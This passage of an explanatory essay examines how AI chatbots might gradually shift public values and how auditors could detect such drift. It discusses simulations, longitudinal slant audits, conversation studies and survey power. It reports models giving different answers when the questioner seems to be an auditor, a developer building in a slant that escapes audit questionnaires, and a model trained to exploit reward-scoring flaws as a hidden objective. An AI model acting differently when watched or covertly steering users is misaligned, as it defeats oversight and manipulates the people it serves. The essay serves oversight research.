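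Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, suggest a way to avoid judging new preferences by their own standards. They would compare how a person's preferences develop under an AI system with how they would have developed under a baseline, such as a human tutor in education. They would then limit both the total difference and how quickly it could grow. This is sensible, but someone has to choose the baseline, and nobody can observe how a whole culture would have developed without AI.

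### What the simulations assume

Several research groups have used computer models to estimate longer-term effects. Tsirtsis and colleagues began with an experiment, asking nine language models from five families to rewrite or draft social media posts while preserving the original meaning. The models still tended to shift the opinions expressed, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism.

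They then simulated a network of about 80,000 real Twitter accounts. Each simulated person repeatedly averaged their original opinion with the opinions in their contacts' posts, and an AI edited the posts of some users. When the AI edited the posts of 60 per cent of users, average opinion on abortion moved by up to 8.9 times the bias the AI would introduce by editing everyone's original opinion once.

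The reason for the amplification is easier to see in a simpler version, in which the AI edits every post and everyone is equally stubborn. Let *s* be the weight people give to their original opinion, and let *p* be how far the AI moves each post towards its own neutral point, as a fraction of the distance. If influence also balances out across the network, the final shift is the one-off bias multiplied by

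(1 − *s*) / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*p*)

With *p* at 0.1, the multiplier is 4.7 when *s* is 0.1, 1.9 when it is 0.3, and 0.9 when it is 0.5. So the network amplifies the bias only if people are fairly easy to influence. The researchers chose those values instead of measuring them. They also assumed that readers respond to the AI's wording as if it were the author's real opinion. Because everyone in the model stays anchored to their original opinion, the whole shift would fade if the AI stopped editing.

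Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, reached almost the opposite result. In their simulation of 1,000 people with personal assistants, AI slowed changes in norms. Each assistant learned its user's values from the past and pulled the user back towards them while social conditions moved on. In the simplest version, people's values trail behind conditions by

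(*a* + *r*) / (*r* × *w*) steps

Here *a* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *r* is how fast it updates its picture of the user, and *w* is how fast people adapt to new conditions. With the researchers' default values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, the lag is 40 steps, compared with 20 if the assistant has no pull.

The slowdown follows directly from the model's assumption that assistants pull people towards their past. Another assumption is that social conditions always change in a direction people should follow. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that if a society were becoming less respectful of human rights, the same slowdown might protect it.

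Their simulated users also have little reason to leave. They decide whether to use the assistant only by how well it matches their current values, and it lags only slightly behind those values. At the default settings, they would use it more than 99 per cent of the time, even as users and assistant both fell behind. This resembles Sahoo's self-concealment, but the researchers built it into the model, so it is not evidence that real users would behave this way.

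An extension of the model fits the scenario in which a company steers its chatbot, because it adds a pull on every assistant towards values chosen by its developer. Suppose two groups would settle at +1 and −1 on some scale without this pull, and the developer's values are at 0. If the developer's pull on people were as strong as the pull of their own circumstances, the groups would settle at +0.5 and −0.5, even if they never spoke to each other. The groups move towards the developer's values because the model assumes a pull in that direction. How far they move depends on the strength of that pull, which nobody has measured over years.

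*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) simulated 50,000 group discussions of controversial statements, with language models playing both the humans and the AI adviser. After seven rounds in mixed groups, a neutral adviser had shifted average ratings by about 0.07 points on a five-point scale, compared with discussions without an adviser. An adviser that disagreed with people and knew their personal profiles shifted ratings by about 0.21 points. In groups of like-minded people, a neutral adviser had a larger effect, about 0.12 points, and moderated their views.

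These figures omit the direction of each difference, so random variation alone would produce a number above zero. They also show how language models respond to other language models, and people may respond differently. Grisold and Schneider offer their results as hypotheses to test.

### Ten years is not eight weeks

Sceptics can point out that few past campaigns had a measurable effect, and that hidden persuasion barely moved opinion in the stealth experiment. The best reply is that neither closely resembles these scenarios. *Encounter* printed the same articles for all of its small readership, whereas a chatbot can talk individually to a huge number of people for years at little cost. The stealth experiment tested eight weeks of passing remarks about one policy, which is weak evidence about the effect of ten years of exposure to a general outlook, particularly if a small part of each shift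 is permanent.

There is also a strong case against alarm. People spend most of their limited attention on things other than politics and morals. They can compare different chatbots' answers and stop using one that lectures them. A company that pushed hard enough to change a norm might therefore lose the users it wanted to influence.

These protections work better in some scenarios than in others. Competition helps most when one company promotes a view that its rivals reject, and much less when rivals share a bias, because users can't escape it by switching chatbots. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different families leaned in largely similar directions, possibly because they were trained on much of the same text. Members of an online community may also not want to leave a swarm if they think its agents are their friends.

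A long campaign would be difficult for its sponsor too. A company that wanted to shift a norm over ten years would have to reproduce the same slant in every new model, keep its purpose secret as employees came and went, and keep the product running. LinkedIn used AI to rewrite its members' posts for more than two years, then dropped the feature. Nobody has to maintain unplanned drift or keep it secret, so it could last longer than a deliberate campaign. Investigators would also have no sponsor to expose or internal documents to find.

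## How a slow AI campaign could be detected

Most past campaigns were discovered because somebody traced their funding or obtained internal files. A campaign run through a chatbot might need little money, few staff and no fake accounts, but it would still have to change what the chatbot tells people. Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders could therefore detect it by asking the chatbot questions. If the campaign worked, it would also leave traces in users' conversations and eventually in public opinion, though traces further from the chatbot would be harder to link to it.

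### Asking the same questions every week

Auditors ask a chatbot fixed questions and repeat them over time, across versions or across rival systems. Most audits so far have measured political slant. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six leading models three sets of political survey questions, and all six leaned left on all three. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used role-play instead and found that seven of eight models leaned left. The eighth, Grok, leaned right on average, but its scores varied so much that the lean could be due to chance.

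A change in slant would be better evidence of a campaign than the slant itself. *Changing Tunes* asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 political questions every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed mostly neutral but drifted slightly to the right, often when a company released a new version. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (2026) also found newer GPT models less left-leaning than older ones. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* compared seven chatbots on political quizzes and found that only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted. However, a short quiz could easily miss a drift as small as the one in *Changing Tunes*.

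Occasional audits can also miss brief changes. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations the same questions twice a day for 30 days in September and October 2026. They scored the long-term effects of 40 actions by American presidents and 15 imagined reforms. The scores were mostly stable, but Vasilyev identified three changes in the services:

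- Mistral moved the account to a new interface. From that day the chatbot's comments were three to four times as long, its scores were milder, and its stated confidence fell by about a point on a five-point scale. The most visible sign was a renamed option.
- Claude Sonnet 5 wrote longer comments and rated the reforms as less contested on six days. On exactly those days it also gave a different date for the end of its training data, so Anthropic may have been running a different model or configuration under the same name.
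- Claude Opus 5 became much more neutral on five days in one week. It normally scored at most 2.5 per cent of the presidents' actions as having no real effect, but on those days the share rose to 8 or 14 per cent, depending on the setting. Anthropic's published system prompt had not changed, and Vasilyev does not know the cause.

None of these changes looks like a campaign, since the answers mostly became more cautious instead of favouring one side. But they show that a chatbot's judgements can shift for days, or permanently, with almost nothing for users to notice. A monthly audit could easily have missed the Opus episode.

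Other researchers have found similar jumps. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models over more than 100 days. According to Vasilyev, it found both gradual drift and sudden jumps, some of which matched no known update.

Frequent audits are expensive because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) recommends repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times. Asking ten systems 500 questions, 20 times each, every week would produce 5.2 million answers a year. In September 2025, while Texas legislators were debating a bill to restrict abortion medication, Metaxa and Engler's own weekly project recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals to answer questions about abortion. The rise was gone a week later.

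### What an audit can miss

A chatbot's answers depend partly on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel tested this with 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans disagree most. When the models had no information about the person asking, their answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions. When the person claimed to be a conservative Republican, that share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent. When asked to describe the likely questioner, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic 94 per cent of the time. A developer could therefore build in a slant that appeared in ordinary conversation but not in an audit questionnaire.

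Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran a more realistic audit of 7,500 conversations, in which scripted users revealed their politics through small talk before asking about a political issue. On abortion, Claude took a position with 35 per cent of strongly conservative users and almost no one else. Grok 4.3 adapted its answers to suit conservatives but, unlike Grok 3, not liberals. Timoneda reports that Grok's average position stayed about the same between the two versions, so a single bias score would not have shown the change.

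Averaging could also have hidden the stealth campaign on universal basic income. That chatbot argued against each user's existing view, so an auditor who averaged its answers to supporters and opponents might have found little slant. To catch this kind of persuasion, auditors have to compare what a chatbot tells different users.

Audits also have to test long conversations. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) reports that a model's stances drift as it accumulates context, and that memory features increase this drift. An audit that opens a new chat for every question reveals little about an assistant that someone has used for two years.

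Omissions are harder to spot than false or slanted claims. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested whether models would help users criticise governments and leaders. According to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*, a model would often draft a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles but refuse to write one against the leaders of China, Saudi Arabia or Thailand. The board sent its requests from Australia, where no law forbids such criticism. Some models refused none of the flyer requests.

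A user can see when a chatbot refuses to answer, but if it leaves out the best argument on one side, only someone who already knows that argument will notice. Auditors could look for such omissions by listing the main arguments in advance and counting how many appear in each answer.

Comparing rival AI models won't reveal a bias they all share. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had people write political paragraphs both alone and with Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT. Readers thought the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs had more extreme opinions, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale. No two models produced significant distortions in opposite directions on any measure. Comparing the models only with each other would have missed most of the distortion, but the researchers could also compare them with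 the paragraphs people wrote alone.

Detecting drift over years would also require a fixed reference, such as archived human answers or a model whose files the auditors have saved. A model that only its provider can run is a poor reference. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that the provider can change how it delivers the model under the same name, or replace or withdraw it.

### Looking inside the developer

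Researchers with access to a model's internals have a better chance of finding a hidden aim than those who can only send it messages. Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used during training, then asked four teams who did not know this to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using the model's internals and training data. The fourth team failed. It could only send the model messages, as is the case for most outside auditors of commercial chatbots. The test covered only one planted objective, and the teams knew there was something to find.

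If a company steered its chatbot through the system prompt, a dated record of every change to that prompt would be simpler evidence. Anthropic publishes its system prompts, and xAI began publishing Grok's after the "white genocide" episode, but Metaxa and Engler describe disclosure across the industry as inconsistent. The Opus episode shows that published prompts are not enough. A useful record would also include changes to the model, its safety filters and the sources it searches, and who approved each change.

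On 1 July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement on companies that steer their AI systems towards undisclosed ideological goals. The statement addresses whether this deceives consumers who expect something else, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement* reports that a company could reduce its liability by clearly disclosing the steering, and that the FTC is generally less concerned about accidental errors.

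The proposal also has a political purpose. The FTC said that a Colorado law appears to coerce companies into altering AI output to advance the state's ideological objectives. The digital rights group EFF (2026) objected that the policy would restrict speech in advance based on viewpoint and force companies to publish disclaimers. It also argued that language models are not objective representations of truth. If so, regulators would have no neutral answers to measure steering against.

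A code of practice under the EU's AI Act calls on developers of large models to reduce the potential for harmful manipulation. Metaxa and Engler think this could cover manipulation of politically relevant answers. But a duty to reduce this risk does not necessarily give outsiders the records they would need to check whether developers have done so.

### Searching real conversations

A chatbot company can also look for effects in its users' conversations. *Who's in Charge* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, looked for conversations that could distort a user's value judgements, actions or beliefs about reality. For value judgements, the warning sign was a user who handed moral decisions to Claude, for example by asking whether a partner was abusive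 and accepting the verdict without question.

One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations. In a validation test, more than 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, although one level is a large error on a scale of four.

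About 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. Severe potential to distort value judgements was less common, but still above 1 in 10,000. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one of the three kinds.

Sharma and colleagues then searched for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user expressing regret. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, but none of distorted value judgements.

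That is weak evidence that Claude didn't distort anyone's values, because the method could detect a distorted value judgement only if the user recognised it and told Claude in the same conversation. Someone whose values had shifted gradually would have no reason to do so. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they could not follow anyone over time.

Among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, partly because the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed. Users also rated these conversations more positively than average, so a company that waited for complaints might receive very few.

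The study measured how often users let Claude make judgements for them, not which values Claude's verdicts favoured. To find a campaign, a company would have to check whether its chatbot's verdicts favoured the same values across many conversations, and whether this changed after an update. Outsiders can't easily run that check, because the company that might be behind the campaign holds the data.

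### How "delve" spread into speech

The best example of detecting a chatbot's influence on a population is *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), which studied words that early versions of ChatGPT overused, such as "delve". The researchers identified these words by asking GPT models to polish human texts and counting which words became more common. A writer can paste in a chatbot's words without adopting them, so they looked at speech. The latest version of the study covers 824,634 podcast episodes that passed a test for unscripted conversation.

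"Delve" might have become more popular even without ChatGPT, so Yakura and colleagues built a comparison series called a synthetic control. They took words that ChatGPT uses about as often as people do, and weighted them so that their combined use closely matched that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They then used the same weighted mix to estimate how often people would have said "delve" after that date without ChatGPT.

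Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44 per cent more science and technology episodes than the comparison predicted, with a margin of error from 22 to 63 per cent. Sports podcasts showed no rise.

Two checks support the result. The researchers applied the same method to the comparison words, and hardly any produced a gap as large. They also tested 28 earlier dates as if ChatGPT had come out on each one, and found no rise in the words typical of ChatGPT after those dates.

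An experiment with 496 people showed how the words could spread. Participants played a picture game with a chatbot that secretly stuck to one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When they later described new pictures aloud without the chatbot, they used its word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. Only 15 people noticed the pattern.

The rise in "delve" didn't last. By early 2026 the word was about 15 per cent less common in science and technology podcasts than expected from the comparison. People may have started avoiding it once the media described it as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models also use it less. Exposing a campaign might weaken a shift in values in the same way, if people dislike learning where their new opinion came from. But other words, including "boast" and "meticulous", stayed popular.

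### Why values are harder to track than words

Researchers can count words exactly, but they have to infer values from survey answers or behaviour, and small changes in a question's wording can change the answers. Yakura and colleagues also had podcasts from every month, whereas large international surveys of values often take place years apart.

It is also harder to find a control for a change in values than for a change in word use. "Delve" can become more common without affecting most other words, so other words make a reasonable control. Values are more closely connected. A change in views about marriage would probably also affect views about children and religion, which would make those views a poor control.

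ChatGPT also had a clear release date, and for about 18 months one model with unusual word choices dominated the market. A slow campaign might have no obvious start, and its target might use several chatbots.

One part of the method could still work for values. Auditors could measure how strongly a popular chatbot favors one side on each of 100 questions about values, then check whether public opinion moves most on the questions where the chatbot is most one-sided. If opinion moved just as much on questions where the chatbot was neutral, the chatbot would be a less likely cause.

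### How large a survey would have to be

Small shifts take very large surveys to detect. Imagine researchers comparing people who used a slanted chatbot with people who did not, and looking for a difference of 0.034 SD, the effect in the stealth experiment. They want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it is real, which statisticians call 80 per cent power, and accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is no effect. The number of people they need in each group is

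2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.034² ≈ 13,600

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The formula divides by the square of the effect, so halving the effect quadruples the sample. Detecting an effect of 0.36 SD, like that of the one open conversation, takes about 120 people per group. Detecting 0.005 SD, the permanent shift per eight weeks in the earlier hypothetical calculation, would take more than 600,000 per group.

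Researchers need far fewer people if they survey the same people repeatedly (a panel). Much of the variation in answers comes from differences that existed before the campaign, and a baseline survey lets researchers subtract most of it. The required sample is multiplied by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between people's earlier and later answers. The 13,600 people per group falls to about 4,900 if *r* is 0.8 and to about 2,600 if *r* is 0.9.

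Velez and colleagues measured opinions of universal basic income before their experiment began. Their final comparison had 2,566 people and a margin of error of about 0.035 SD. Without the baseline measurements, the margin would have been about 0.078 SD, judging by the group sizes alone, and they would have needed nearly five times as many people to get the same precision. In panels, though, some people drop out, and asking repeatedly about a subject can make the rest think about it more.

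It also helps if a company releases a new model to some users before others, because those still waiting form a comparison group, like the judges who took the economics course in later years. Researchers can survey each person both before and after they get the model, so they need fewer people. But if the company launches country by country, the number of countries matters more than the number of people, because an election or a recession can shift a whole country's answers at once.

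After ten years, the total shift in the earlier calculation would be 0.3 SD, which a study could detect with only about 175 people per group. By then, though, there might be no comparable group of people who had avoided the chatbots.

### The search for communism in Hollywood films

In 1947 the US House Un-American Activities Committee held hearings on communist influence in Hollywood. The novelist Ayn Rand testified that the 1944 film *Song of Russia* was propaganda, partly because it showed Russians smiling. The same year, FBI sources complained that *It's a Wonderful Life* used a common communist trick by making a banker the villain to discredit bankers. Ten film-makers who refused to answer the committee's questions went to prison for contempt of Congress. The studios blacklisted them, and later many others.

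The suspicion had some basis. Several of the Hollywood Ten had belonged to the Communist Party, and the studios had made pro-Soviet films during the war, when the Soviet Union was an American ally. But in 1956 Dorothy Jones, who had analysed films for the US government during the war, published a study of the Ten's films, in which she concluded that they did not contain communist propaganda.

The committee's supporters started with people they suspected and then treated ordinary plots as evidence. Content analysis is a better safeguard because it applies the same criteria to every film, as an audit does to a chatbot's answers. False alarms can also change a culture. Jones found that Hollywood made fewer films about social problems in the years after the hearings, although competition from television was also changing the industry.

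Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when the thing it detects is rare. Suppose auditors run 10,000 checks, each on one chatbot and one topic, and 10 of these involve a deliberate slant. The test catches 9 of the 10, but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,990, or about 500. Fewer than 2 per cent of the roughly 509 alarms are real.

Repeating the test on the flagged cases would leave about 8 real slants and 25 false alarms, and a third round would leave about 7 real slants and 1 false alarm. But this works only if the errors are random. A chatbot that leans one way for an innocent reason would be flagged every time.

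### Why a shift does not prove intent

A chatbot can become slanted without anyone planning it. Its training data may contain more of one view than another, or a company may avoid a subject for fear of being sued. The Oversight Board suggested both explanations for the refusals it found but could not determine the cause, according to PBS's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*. The slant in Grok's explanations of abortion posts came from a general guideline that did not mention abortion.

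A new slant in a company's chatbot would be more suspicious if it favoured a policy that would benefit the company, rival chatbots showed no such change, and it disappeared whenever the questions looked like an audit. Even then, a rogue employee could be responsible rather than the company. Proving who intended the slant would probably take internal records or a witness, as it did with the tobacco companies.

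If auditors can show that a chatbot's answers have shifted, they can warn its users and press the company to correct the slant, even before anyone knows who caused it.
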